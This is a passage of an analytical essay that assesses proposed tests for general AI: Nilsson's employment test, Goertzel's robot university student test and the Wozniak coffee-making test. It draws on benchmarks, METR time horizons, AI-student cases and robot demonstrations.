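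Newer models also fell short of the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models in the title and four others in November, and none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two of Anthropic's models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

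This trial tests whether AI does work "acceptably" more directly than the benchmarks do, because an employer set the standard for work it needed. But it covers only a few tasks at one research organisation, Epoch, whose standard may be higher than most employers'. For example, a client who wants a quick chart might accept work that Epoch would send back.

The zero also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI can do, the score for the remaining tasks will stay at zero however much AI improves. This is Nilsson's buggy-whip problem on a small scale, and a fixed list of tasks would solve it.

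### Long tasks done half the time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses their ability as a length of time. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task in a large set, then give the same tasks to a model and plot its success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which its success rate is 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may finish much faster than a person would.

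*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR needed the new tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026), and models were failing fewer and fewer of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR researcher found that forecasts made in January for the whole of 2026 looked much too conservative a month later.

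A time horizon of 27 hours may sound like most of a working week, but an employer also needs reliability. Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a model has a much shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. A simple curve that fits both numbers is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and k is about 0.53. On this curve the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about nine seconds. That is an extrapolation far beyond the data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't give a 99% horizon, because it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure one accurately. METR does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow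 at a similar rate.

An employee who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks has time for about 71 tasks of 27 hours each. A model with a 27-hour horizon would fail about 35 of them. If the failures were predictable, an employer could give those tasks to people. Otherwise, someone would have to check all 71, which can take a large part of the time that the model saved.

METR can detect failures easily because it mostly uses tasks a computer can score. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

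A 27-hour horizon also doesn't carry over to other occupations. The tasks behind METR's earlier estimates were chosen to represent research and software engineering. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the Remote Labor Index but failed, because the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which wasn't true of the index's freelance projects.

The ORGWorld benchmark is closer to a real job because an agent must work through a simulated nine-hour day, following the organisation's rules as its responsibilities change. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If each day's result were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about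 16% of the time. Human employees would also fail some days, so this figure would be more informative alongside their score on the same simulation.

### Work that needs a body or a human presence

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents provide almost no evidence about the 17 jobs in Nilsson's sample that are not screen-only. GDPval excludes manual work, and the Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, tutoring and project management. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" general AI, but only under a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs.

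There is much less evidence on manual work. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo Sim, in which a model controls two simulated robot arms, and reported a score of 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe treats this result as evidence that general models can transfer some of their ability to physical control, but warns against reading it as a measure of real-world productivity. The simulation leaves out wear on the arms and the work of clearing up dropped objects.

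A robot in a paid job, such as packing boxes or assembling machines, would be better evidence, but only if its operator reported more than the number of robots or parts moved. To count toward Nilsson's fraction, a deployment report would also have to give the hours worked, the output compared with a human worker's and how often people stepped in. Suppose a packing robot needs help six times an hour, for two minutes each time. That takes 12 minutes of a person's time every hour, so five such robots need one full-time attendant. If each robot packs half as fast as a person, that attendant is needed to keep up the output of two and a half packers.

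The report would also need to list the parts of the job the robots did. A hand packer may fetch materials, notice damaged goods and clean the work area. A robot that only moves items from a conveyor into a box has taken over one task, and employers have long used special-purpose machines for single tasks.

### What AI can do and what employers use it for

Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use more than doubled. But these figures measure adoption, so they count a paralegal who asks a chatbot to shorten an email the same as one who has it draft a contract, and neither use means that AI has replaced the paralegal.

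Layoff counts are a rough measure of how many workers AI has replaced. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is equal to about 1% of the 9 million US employees in nine of Nilsson's jobs. The count could be too low, because it includes only companies that name AI as the reason in regulatory filings and leaves out jobs that employers never advertised. It could also be too high, because a company cutting costs may prefer to give AI as the reason.

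Freelance work is better for comparing capability with adoption, because clients can change whom they hire for each project. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI after the release of ChatGPT. Education, history and ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, while hourly rates became more useful.

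When that study ended, the best agent could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two figures cover different mixes of work, but together they suggest demand for human work can fall before AI can do whole projects. Clients may do part of the work themselves with AI, or accept something less polished because it costs almost nothing. AI can also create work for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that research by OpenAI and Upwork found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects.

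Low job losses therefore don't show that AI has failed Nilsson's test. A system that could do all 22 jobs would pass on capability before any employer bought it, and unemployment might stay low even after employers did, if the people it replaced found other work. Low losses aren't evidence of a pass either, and high losses wouldn't settle the matter, because a recession can put millions out of work without any improvement in AI. Over a longer period, labour-market figures can provide a check on capability claims. If AI could supposedly do most paid work at a lower cost, but employers still hadn't changed whom they hired after several years, people would have good reason to doubt that its work was acceptable.

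### Nilsson's fraction at the end of 2026

Of the work covered by Nilsson's fraction, AI has made clear progress only on work done entirely on a screen. It does well on self-contained documents and research, its software horizon has grown from about an hour to more than a day of human work, and in a year it has gone from completing almost no freelance multimedia projects to completing about two in five. These are gains on tasks and projects, however, and under the all-or-nothing version of the score they are not enough to credit AI with any of the 22 jobs.

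With partial credit, the overall score depends mostly on the scorer's choices. Suppose a benchmark score equals the share of each screen-only job that AI can do, and AI gets no credit for the other jobs. The five screen-only jobs make up 23% of the possible score if all jobs are weighted equally, but about 6% if jobs are weighted by employment.

| Evidence used for screen-only jobs | Equal weights | Employment weights |
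|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 74% | 17% | 5% |
| Remote Labor Index, 41.3% | 9% | 3% |
| Epoch AI's employee standard, no tasks passed | 0% | 0% |

None of these is a good estimate. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index were not designed around Nilsson's five jobs. Their top scores also belong to different models, so combining them would break the rule that one system has to do everything. Giving no credit for the other 17 jobs makes the score too low, because receptionists and lodging managers do some of their work on a computer.

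Researchers also disagree about which work should get the most weight. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from the US government's list of occupations. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to compare expensive models, but because it selects the work where AI is most useful, a high score would be weak evidence that AI can do a wide range of jobs.

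To produce a defensible figure, testers would need to have a single system attempt whole jobs from a list fixed in advance, ask employers to judge the results, and record every human intervention. They could start with the five screen-only jobs in Nilsson's sample, but even a perfect result on those would not show that the system can do physical jobs such as washing dishes or helping a roofer.

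## Goertzel's robot college student test

Ben Goertzel, a co-author of the roadmap by Adams and colleagues, said in *New Scientist* in 2012 that he would accept that general AI existed once a robot could enrol in a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans, and get its degree". Muehlhauser, who quotes Goertzel in his post for MIRI, thought this test was probably harder than making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen but easier than Nilsson's test.

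Nilsson left others to list the jobs and decide what counts as acceptable work. Universities already do the equivalent for a degree by publishing the syllabus, setting the pass marks, appointing the examiners and keeping the records. A degree also involves dozens of assessments by different people over several years, so luck matters less than it does in a five-minute chat.

As of December 2026, no AI appears to have received an ordinary degree. But AI models can pass many of the exams, and at least two universities have enrolled an AI system as a student.

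### A classroom without a robot

The roadmap by Adams and colleagues includes a similar test called school learning, which is set in a high school and gives the AI no physical body. The AI is a character in a simplified virtual classroom, which a real class sees on a big screen. The real teacher and students appear in the virtual classroom as avatars. The AI doesn't have to keep its balance, and it doesn't have to interpret video or recognise speech because recording equipment translates events in the room into symbols. Where the equipment isn't good enough, hidden staff may do the translating, and the students shouldn't know about them.

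The AI has to learn new material. In one sample task, it starts with a few basic concepts, such as number, variable and function, and has to work through a textbook from simple problems to advanced ones, using the techniques the book explains. Graders also assess how it approaches problems with the teacher and classmates. They can survey the students about its social behaviour and check whether its presence affects how much the class learns. Most degrees don't measure these social factors directly.

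Since 2012, it has become routine for AI models to do the listening and reading that the scenario would have left to hidden staff. Learning has become harder to test, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of algebra before its first lesson and can't start from a few basic concepts.

### The terms of enrolment

Goertzel's single sentence leaves most of the checklist open.

| What the test must fix | What Goertzel proposed | What remains open |
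|---|---|---|
| The system tested | "A robot" | Whether it needs a body, and whether its makers may replace the AI model during the degree |
| The task and setting | Enrol in a human university and take classes as people do | Which subject and university, and whether an online degree counts |
| The human help allowed | Nothing stated | Who carries it to class, converts the course material and chooses what to hand in |
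| The pass mark and its judge | The university awards the degree | Whether the staff know that the student is an AI |
| The number of tries and the deadline | Nothing stated | How many applications, retakes and years the rules allow |

Whether an AI can pass depends most on whether the test requires a physical body. If "robot" is meant literally, an AI running on a laptop fails regardless of its grades. If an online degree counts, the AI only has to read, write and upload files, so the test covers only work done on a computer, like Ng's test.

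The difficulty of the test also depends on the degree subject. A mathematics student mostly needs to solve problems on paper, while a chemistry student has to work in a laboratory and a nursing student has to look after patients. If any degree counts, developers will choose the easiest one. They could also enrol an AI in many online programmes and report only the one it finished.

Staff who know that a student is an AI may make allowances for it or mark it more harshly. If they don't know, the AI has to pass as a person for several years, which would bring back the deception that Nilsson wanted to remove. Whoever enrolled the AI would probably also be breaking the university's rules.

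Developers also replace their models every few months, so a system that enrolled in 2025 might have none of its original components by graduation. Human students change over four years too, but they do so by learning. If developers may swap in a better model before each exam, the degree would show the AI industry's progress over those four years but very little about what the enrolled system did.

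### Getting in

In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics began developing a system to take the country's university entrance exam. The system, called the Todai Robot after the University of Tokyo, scored 511 out of 950 in 2015, against a national average of 416. According to Digital Trends' *Robots can now get into college, surpassing human scores on standardized tests*, this gave it an 80% chance of a place at one of 441 private universities or 33 national ones. The system did best in mathematics and history.

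The machine beat most applicants on the entrance exam with 54% of the marks. The exam ranks applicants against each other, so a high rank doesn't require a high score. The result was good evidence that the machine could compete with applicants on a written exam, but weaker evidence that it could follow the courses afterwards.

Ten years later, two students at the University of Applied Arts Vienna, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, submitted an AI art student called Flynn, which they had built from existing tools, as an applicant to their own department. Min (2025) reports in *This AI successfully applied to become an art student at a university* that the application included a portfolio, an interview and a suitability test. Liz Haas, the department's head, said no written rule required students to be human because nobody had thought about it.

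The interviewers knew that Flynn was an AI. Wu (2025) recounts in *Meet Flynn* that one of them asked Flynn what it thought of human students, and that a lecturer said Flynn was not taking a place from a person. Flynn therefore didn't have to beat human applicants. The academic requirements were also light. The department at the University of Applied Arts Vienna invited applications with "No formal education needed" in its advertisement, *BA & MFA in Digital Arts with UBERMORGEN* (2024), so Flynn's admission reveals little about its academic level.

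The Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot, Xueba 01, as a doctoral student in the summer of 2025. Both of its supervisors had helped create it. Li Qingdu, of the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology, led the team that developed the robot and founded the company that produced it. Yang Qingqing, a professor at the academy, designed its appearance (Wang, 2025, *Humanoid robot enrolls in doctoral drama program*). This is hardly a test of whether a robot can win a doctoral place, though such a project can be worthwhile as research.

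### In class

Bina48, a talking robot modelled on a woman called Bina Aspen, was the first well-known robot student, but it took only one course. In autumn 2017 it joined a philosophy of love class at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. The course lasted 16 weeks and had 31 other students, according to Axios' *This robot went to college*. William Barry, who taught the course, had worked with the robot's developers to prepare Bina48. They supplied "mind files" containing the general knowledge of a college student, along with information about the course.

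Bina48 listened over Skype and replied with a synthetic voice. It gave a presentation with a student partner and took part in a debate about nonlethal weapons with students from West Point. A former mayor of the town judged Bina48 and its classmates the winners, Inside Higher Ed reported. The robot also took part in the final exam, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Barry gave it a grade of "superior quality", but the university's provost signed a certificate of participation. Some students had expected the AI to be far more developed, VOA Learning English reported.

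It is hard to say how much of this the robot did, because the judge's verdict in the debate applied to the whole team and the presentation was shared with a partner. Barry said that Bina48 wasn't reading from a script, but he was its teacher, sponsor and examiner, and no one else seems to have marked its work separately.

Someone has to set Flynn up on a laptop or tablet for every class, Min reports. Flynn stores what it hears in a database but speaks only when somebody prompts it, because its makers expected it to talk over everyone otherwise. A language model writes its replies, a voice tool speaks them and an image generator makes its art. Kristler and Ratajczyk told Wu that they then select from the images and adjust the instructions and preferences in Flynn's memory. The lecturers planned to grade Flynn's work like any other student's, but the grade would partly reflect the taste of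 these two art students.

Kristler and Ratajczyk made Flynn as an artwork and never offered it as proof of general AI. A museum in Linz exhibited it from August 2025 to February 2026. Creative Austria's *BETWEEN CODE AND CARE* (2025) describes their collective, Malpractice, as the two of them and "changing AI counterparts". The department's page, University of Applied Arts Vienna's *Flynn by Malpractice*, presents Flynn's diary as both a record of its studies and artistic material. One lecturer called Flynn's art an "ongoing performance".

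Xueba 01 has a body, but it has not been educated like other students. Its four-year curriculum includes special modules on subjects such as cognitive modelling and control of the body, and Wang reports that it was planned to join human doctoral students in class later. NDTV's *'Robots Replacing Students?'* (2025) adds that the robot has a virtual student ID and is supposed to complete a dissertation.

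One team works on the robot's technology and another trains its acting. They record human performers with motion capture and turn the recordings into training data, according to Xinhua's *China's first robot PhD student embarks on artistic AI journey* (2025). Yang explains a character's background and motives, and the robot proposes how to perform the role. By September 2025 the robot could "sing" pieces from three kinds of Chinese opera, but Li said its movements lacked smoothness and aesthetic appeal.

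### Coursework and exams

The broadest study to measure AI performance on written university work is *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 5,579 questions from exams and assignments in 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They put each question to GPT-4 in eight different ways and took the most common answer, which was right 65.8% of the time. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023.

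Counting a question as correct whenever at least one of the eight answers was right raised the figure to 85.1%. A user who could recognise the right answer but not produce it could achieve roughly this score. The same model can therefore look like a weak student or a good one depending on who chooses the answer to submit, so a degree test would need a strict rule about human help.

The researchers also grouped the courses by degree programme and calculated the share of courses that GPT-4 would pass at different pass marks.

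| Programme | Courses passed at 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science, master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Data science, master's | 90% | 70% | 30% |

These figures exclude all project work, and the sample covered only a third to two-thirds of each programme's required courses. GPT-4 also marked the open answers, and it gave slightly higher marks than the human graders on the subset that both marked.

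A student normally has to pass every required course to earn a degree. If a degree has n required courses and an AI has the same independent chance q of passing each, its chance of passing them all at the first attempt is qⁿ. With 30 courses and a 95% chance in each, that is 21%. If the university allows one retake per course, the chance of passing each course becomes 1 − (1 − q)², or 99.75%, and the chance of finishing the degree rises to 93%.

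A retake may not give an AI a fresh chance. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) gave ChatGPT every question three times, and its wording changed but its scores hardly did. An unchanged model may fail a retake for the same reason it failed the first exam, whereas a human student can study in between.

Their study covered all of Aerospace Control Systems, a compulsory third-year course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that had about 115 pieces of assessed work in autumn 2024. The researchers gave all of them to the free version of ChatGPT, which finished with 82.24%, a B. The class average was 84.99%, also a B. The paper's results don't list the shares of the grade shown in the table, but the shares can be derived from them because only this combination gives both totals.

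| Part of the course | Share of the grade | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.24% | 84.99% |

A person handled ChatGPT's inputs and outputs, although the paper's subtitle describes it as passing the course "on its own". For the best results, someone selected the lecture notes that covered each question, pasted in the notes and the question, passed on the homework system's feedback so that ChatGPT could try again, and put the answers into the required format. The researchers deliberately didn't correct or improve the content. Providing notes and follow-up questions raised midterm exam scores by between four and five points compared with providing only a single screenshot of the question.

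Earlier versions had done much worse. *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports that ChatGPT earned 60.6%, a D, in one electrical engineering course and scored 33.3%, 33.3% and 24% on the three exams of another. The courses differ too much for these figures to establish a trend. But by August 2026, Pisan's *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) based a course redesign on the premise that language models can complete most of the assignments in an introductory AI course.

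A 2026 agent could log in to an online course, watch for deadlines, download the readings and submit the work without somebody pasting in the questions. But no study as detailed as the one from Illinois seems to have followed an unaided agent from enrolment to a final grade. Software tasks that take a skilled person a day are within reach of the best models, and many undergraduate assignments are shorter than that. Keeping up the work for a whole semester may be harder. In the ORGWorld simulation, the best model completed about 70% of single working days, and a semester has about seventy weekdays.

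### Projects, laboratories and group work

ChatGPT did worst on the Illinois course's three projects, which required students to write control software, analyse how the system behaved and report on it. Its code usually did the basic job but failed when the parts had to work together or something went wrong. Its reports described methods well but justified design choices poorly. They also contained precise figures that the model had made up, such as a settling time of 2.3 seconds.

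The choice of degree could decide the result. If projects had counted for 60% of the grade, homework for 10% and exams for 30%, ChatGPT would have scored about 75% and the class about 83%, widening the gap from three points to nearly nine. An art or architecture degree, where projects make up almost the whole grade, would have been harder still for that model. Models have improved so much at coding since 2024 that the project score is probably out of date, but nobody has published a repeat of the experiment.

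There is even less evidence about group work. The clearest examples are Bina48's presentation and debate, and the robot received no separate mark for its contribution to either. A degree test would need one, because classmates often cover for a weak group member and might do so even more readily for a famous robot.

The studies of coursework also leave out laboratory work. EPFL's chemistry and life science results come from written questions, so they don't show that GPT-4 could have prepared a sample or used a microscope. A student who couldn't do these things would not get a chemistry degree, even with perfect exam marks. For now, getting a robot to handle lab equipment is a separate problem from getting a model to answer exam questions.

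### The award of a degree

Several machines have taken part in graduation ceremonies. Fox Business' *Humanoid robot 'graduates' from Chinese high school in bizarre ceremony* reported that on July 1, 2025, a humanoid robot called Shuang Shuang walked onto the stage at a high school graduation in Fujian, China, shook a teacher's hand and collected a certificate. The certificate was a ceremonial award, not one the robot had earned by completing the school's courses.

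Xinhua's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026) reports that four of the 30 robots in the first class at a robot school in Hangzhou graduated in 2026 after more than two months of training, and went on to jobs such as museum guide and workshop inspector. This is useful vocational training, and Nilsson might have found it more interesting than a degree. At another training centre, in Xiong'an, human instructors wear virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons to guide robots through movements, and needed more than 1,000 repetitions to teach one to pick something up. Neither programme meets Goertzel's test, which requires a robot to attend a human university and take classes as humans do.

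Flynn and Xueba 01 are the only current candidates with a route to an ordinary qualification. Both started four-year programmes in the autumn of 2025, so neither could finish before 2029 on the normal timetable. Wu said Flynn could progress to a diploma "in theory". Published accounts describe the two students' admission and early training but give no grades.

AI may already have done nearly all the work for a degree awarded to a person. About two-thirds of students at twenty large US public universities used generative AI in the 2023/24 academic year, according to a survey of 95,513 of them published in *Science* and cited by the Austrian university IT:U. Most of these students won't have had AI do all their work. But if one student on an online programme did, and used a good model, the public record would show only an ordinary graduate with an ordinary transcript. The lack of an AI graduate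 is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do the work.

### What an exam measures in a machine

If an AI earned the degree, whether it was generally intelligent would depend on whether university exams measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Davis extends his warning about vocational tests to educational ones in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, where he calls a good result "altogether unreliable" as evidence that an AI knows the material.

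Davis argues, in part, that examiners judge a question's difficulty by how hard people find it. A program might explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a standard school exam question, but not know whether a watermelon can be folded. Exams also seldom reward admitting ignorance. He adds that a change of format that a person would barely notice can ruin a program's answer, and that a test may not reveal rare but absurd mistakes.

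Davis was writing about GPT-3 and older systems, and current models can handle his watermelon example. The EPFL results also suggest that machines and people partly agree about what is difficult. GPT-4's accuracy was 38 points lower on bachelor's questions that instructors rated "very hard" than on those they rated "very easy", though the difference between "easy" and "hard" questions was only 11.5 points.

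His point about absurd mistakes has held up better. An exam averages over many questions, so one ridiculous answer loses only a few marks, but the same mistake in an aircraft's control system could do much more harm. Examiners can tolerate this with human students because someone who gets 90% in control theory rarely believes something ridiculous about the other 10%. They can't be as sure about a model that invents a settling time.

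A model may also have trained on the questions it has to answer, since textbooks, lecture notes and old exams are all over the internet. The Illinois final exam was especially vulnerable to this because its automatically graded part consisted of new variants of the homework and its written part mostly reused midterm problems with small changes. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the solutions to the midterm problems, which the human students also had, its score barely improved, so it didn't need them to do well. But the experiment can't distinguish a model that understands control theory from one that has seen thousands of similar problems. Examiners could reduce this uncertainty by writing new questions, preferably about results published after the model's training ended.

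A defender of Goertzel's test can reply that a degree requires much more than passing an exam. A student has to learn new material for years, build on earlier courses, satisfy many different examiners and often finish with a long piece of independent work. This would be hard to do by memorising old questions. If a machine started out ignorant, as it does in the school learning scenario, earning a degree would convincingly demonstrate general learning.

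Language models already contain most of the syllabus before they take any classes. A simple check would be to give the AI every course's final exam before the first lecture. If it passes them all, four years of attendance add almost nothing to the evidence, because the degree certifies knowledge the system already had. If it fails some and passes them after taking the classes, with no change of model, the improvement measures learning. Goertzel's wording doesn't include this comparison, but he probably intended the requirement to "take classes" to establish that the AI can learn.

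Requiring a body also makes the test more valid, because a robot student would have to find the right room, handle laboratory glass, notice when a study partner was fed up and get home afterwards. A version without a body is much easier to run and to judge, but it leaves out most of these abilities. It tests only reading and writing in one subject, which is a narrower range of work than even the five screen-only jobs in Nilsson's sample.

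### Who is allowed to graduate

When Goertzel proposed the test, machines clearly lacked the ability to pass it, so universities needed no rules to exclude them. Such rules may matter more now. Universities award degrees to certify what people can do, and AI has made this harder. IT:U, an Austrian university, reports that in 2026 a completed assignment is much weaker evidence of a student's skills than it used to be. FHWien der WKW, also in Austria, is rethinking the master's thesis because a text no longer reliably indicates what its author understood.

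Some instructors have accepted AI and changed their courses. Pisan's course at the University of Washington Bothell had no AI policy in 2023 but required students to use AI in 2026. The students also build a large language model from scratch so that they understand the tool. Other efforts aim to prove that a human did the work. In October 2026 Proudly Human, a start-up founded by a former chief scientist of Australia, announced a "trust mark" for degrees that students have personally earned, according to Times Higher Education's *New 'trust mark' promises to certify 'personally earned' degrees* (2026). An AI could earn perfect marks and still be ineligible for such a degree, because the trust mark is meant to exclude AI.

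Rules can also make the test too easy. The university in Vienna could admit Flynn because its regulations did not mention humans, and the one in Shanghai wrote a curriculum for its robot. A university that wants publicity could award the first AI degree for work that no other department would accept, while a stricter university could refuse a system that had outscored all its students. In either case, people would reasonably continue to disagree about AI.

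A university could mark an AI system's work without awarding it a degree, and so wouldn't have to decide whether a machine can be a graduate. It would choose an ordinary degree in advance, enter a single named system for every required course, and mix its work with the students' so that examiners don't know whose work they are marking. Laboratory and oral assessments couldn't be blind, but outside examiners could judge them. The university would then publish a transcript, the first-week exam results, and a log of all human help.

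A transcript would also provide a partial score, which the test lacks. The formula for Nilsson's fraction can calculate this score, with courses in place of jobs and credits as the weights.

An AI that passed everything in a 180-credit degree except 30 credits of laboratory work would score 83%. Calling it nearly a graduate would be wrong, because the university would not let a human student skip the laboratory work either. But the list of failed courses would show exactly what was missing.

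## The coffee test and furniture assembly by robots

In a 2007 interview with the Brazilian magazine IDG Now, Steve Wozniak predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". He never proposed making coffee as a test. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the interview at length. Wozniak expected each robot to "kind of do one thing well". He thought a person needs ten or twenty years of learning to make coffee, because the task includes entering a house, taking a wrong turn, finding the kitchen and recognising what might be a coffee machine. He added that nobody could program this, since people learn it by watching others.

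Charcoal Design objected that Wozniak had confused learning with problem-solving. It argued that visitors find a friend's kitchen in seconds, and that Deep Blue beat Kasparov because its programmers had done the learning for it. Assembly Magazine reports that Wozniak later turned his doubt into a challenge, asking inventors for a robot that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee. That would be easier than making coffee in an unfamiliar house, because an inventor could study Wozniak's house in advance.

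### From a doubt to a protocol

Adams and colleagues turned the remark into a procedure they called the Wozniak test. The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder and go in once invited. Then it has to find the kitchen and the household's coffee and equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask questions, and sometimes has to, but nobody may help it physically.

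In the sample tasks described by Adams and colleagues, the robot may knock on the wrong door, find nobody at home or meet someone who doesn't want it inside. It has to follow a gesture toward the kitchen without bumping into furniture or pets. If part of the equipment is missing, it has to work out whether the rest will do, since a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't. The researchers thought the main advance would be coordinating all these abilities, because nobody sets up the separate problems for the robot beforehand.

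| What the test must fix | What the protocol says | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The system tested | A robot | Whether engineers may change its software between homes |
| The task and setting | Coffee to the householder's taste, in a typical home | Who chooses the homes, and whether a capsule machine counts |
| The human help allowed | Answers to its questions, but no physical help | Whether a person may steer it from elsewhere |
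| The pass mark and its judge | The robot serves coffee that suits the householder | The success rate required |
| The number of tries and the deadline | Nothing stated | How many homes, and how long each visit may take |

The task and setting are much clearer than in Nilsson's or Goertzel's test. The most serious gap is that the rules do not clearly exclude remote operation. A person who steers the robot from an office gives no physical help in the ordinary sense, so a team could satisfy the wording with hardly any AI. Any modern version has to forbid remote operation.

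### How many cups of coffee are enough

Adams and colleagues compare the robot with a ten-year-old child. They say that after a week of watching and practising in various homes, the child could make coffee in the vast majority of homes. A success rate of 90% is a reasonable reading of "vast majority".

The calculation for Ng's test also applies here, with randomly chosen homes in place of jobs. At 95% confidence, five successes in a row rule out success rates below 55%, ten rule out rates below 74%, and 29 rule out rates below 90%.

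But requiring a perfect run would fail many good robots. A robot that succeeds in 98% of homes would succeed in 29 in a row only 56% of the time. If the organisers use 61 homes and allow two failures, that robot's chance of passing rises to 88%, while a robot that succeeds in 90% of homes still has less than a 5% chance.

A minimal version of the complete protocol would send one named robot to 61 homes, which an outside organisation draws at random from a large pool of volunteers. Each visit could last up to an hour, with no remote operation and no software changes between visits. The robot would pass if the householder accepted the coffee in at least 59 homes. The organisers would announce the trial beforehand and publish every visit, so that a company couldn't run several trials and report only the best. The random draw also settles whether to include capsule machines, because they would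 appear about as often as the volunteers own them.

### Coffee in familiar kitchens

As of December 2026, no team appears to have attempted the whole protocol. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), an investor's commentary published in July, still treated a robot's ability to make a cup of coffee as an open question. Several robots have made coffee and others have worked in unfamiliar homes, but the table has no confirmed case of a robot doing both.

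| Robot | Coffee | Home new to the robot | Remote operator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 01 (January 2024) | Yes, from a capsule | No | No, by the company's account | One video |
| ELLMER (2025) | Yes | No, but with unfamiliar drawers | No | Demonstration only |
| Memo | Yes, espresso | Unclear | Unclear | Demonstration only |
| π0.5 (2025) | No | Yes | No | 94% with unfamiliar objects |
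| Helix 02 (January 2026) | No | No | No | One four-minute run |
| SeeLight S1 (June 2026) | No, breakfast | No, a model apartment | Unclear | Demonstration only |
| HomeBody (September 2026) | No | Yes | No | Demonstration only |
| Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | No | Yes | No | 56% |
| Tau Robotics (December 2026) | No, a burger | Unclear | Unclear | One video |

Figure 01, a humanoid robot from the US company Figure, made coffee with a capsule machine, so it didn't have to measure grounds or pour hot water. It also didn't have to find a kitchen or ask anyone how they liked their coffee.

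ELLMER brewed the coffee itself in a study led by PhD student Ruaridh Mon-Williams and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Edinburgh (2025)). The robot is an arm with seven movable joints. According to The Engineer, it interprets a spoken request, looks around the kitchen and finds a mug by working out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. It then mixes ground coffee with water from a kettle.

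This covers much of the middle of the protocol, including the search for equipment. But a lone arm can't come in from the street or carry the cup to another room, and it used a set ratio of coffee to water, so it couldn't adjust the strength to a householder's taste. The photograph in the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* shows the robot pouring into a cup that a person is holding, which Adams and colleagues would have to count as physical help.

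In a kitchen in Mountain View, California, Memo, a wheeled robot from the start-up Sunday Robotics, filled the metal basket of an espresso machine with ground coffee and pressed it down, TechSpot reports. An espresso machine requires more dexterity than a capsule machine, but a robot that has practised on one model may still be unable to use a stovetop pot.

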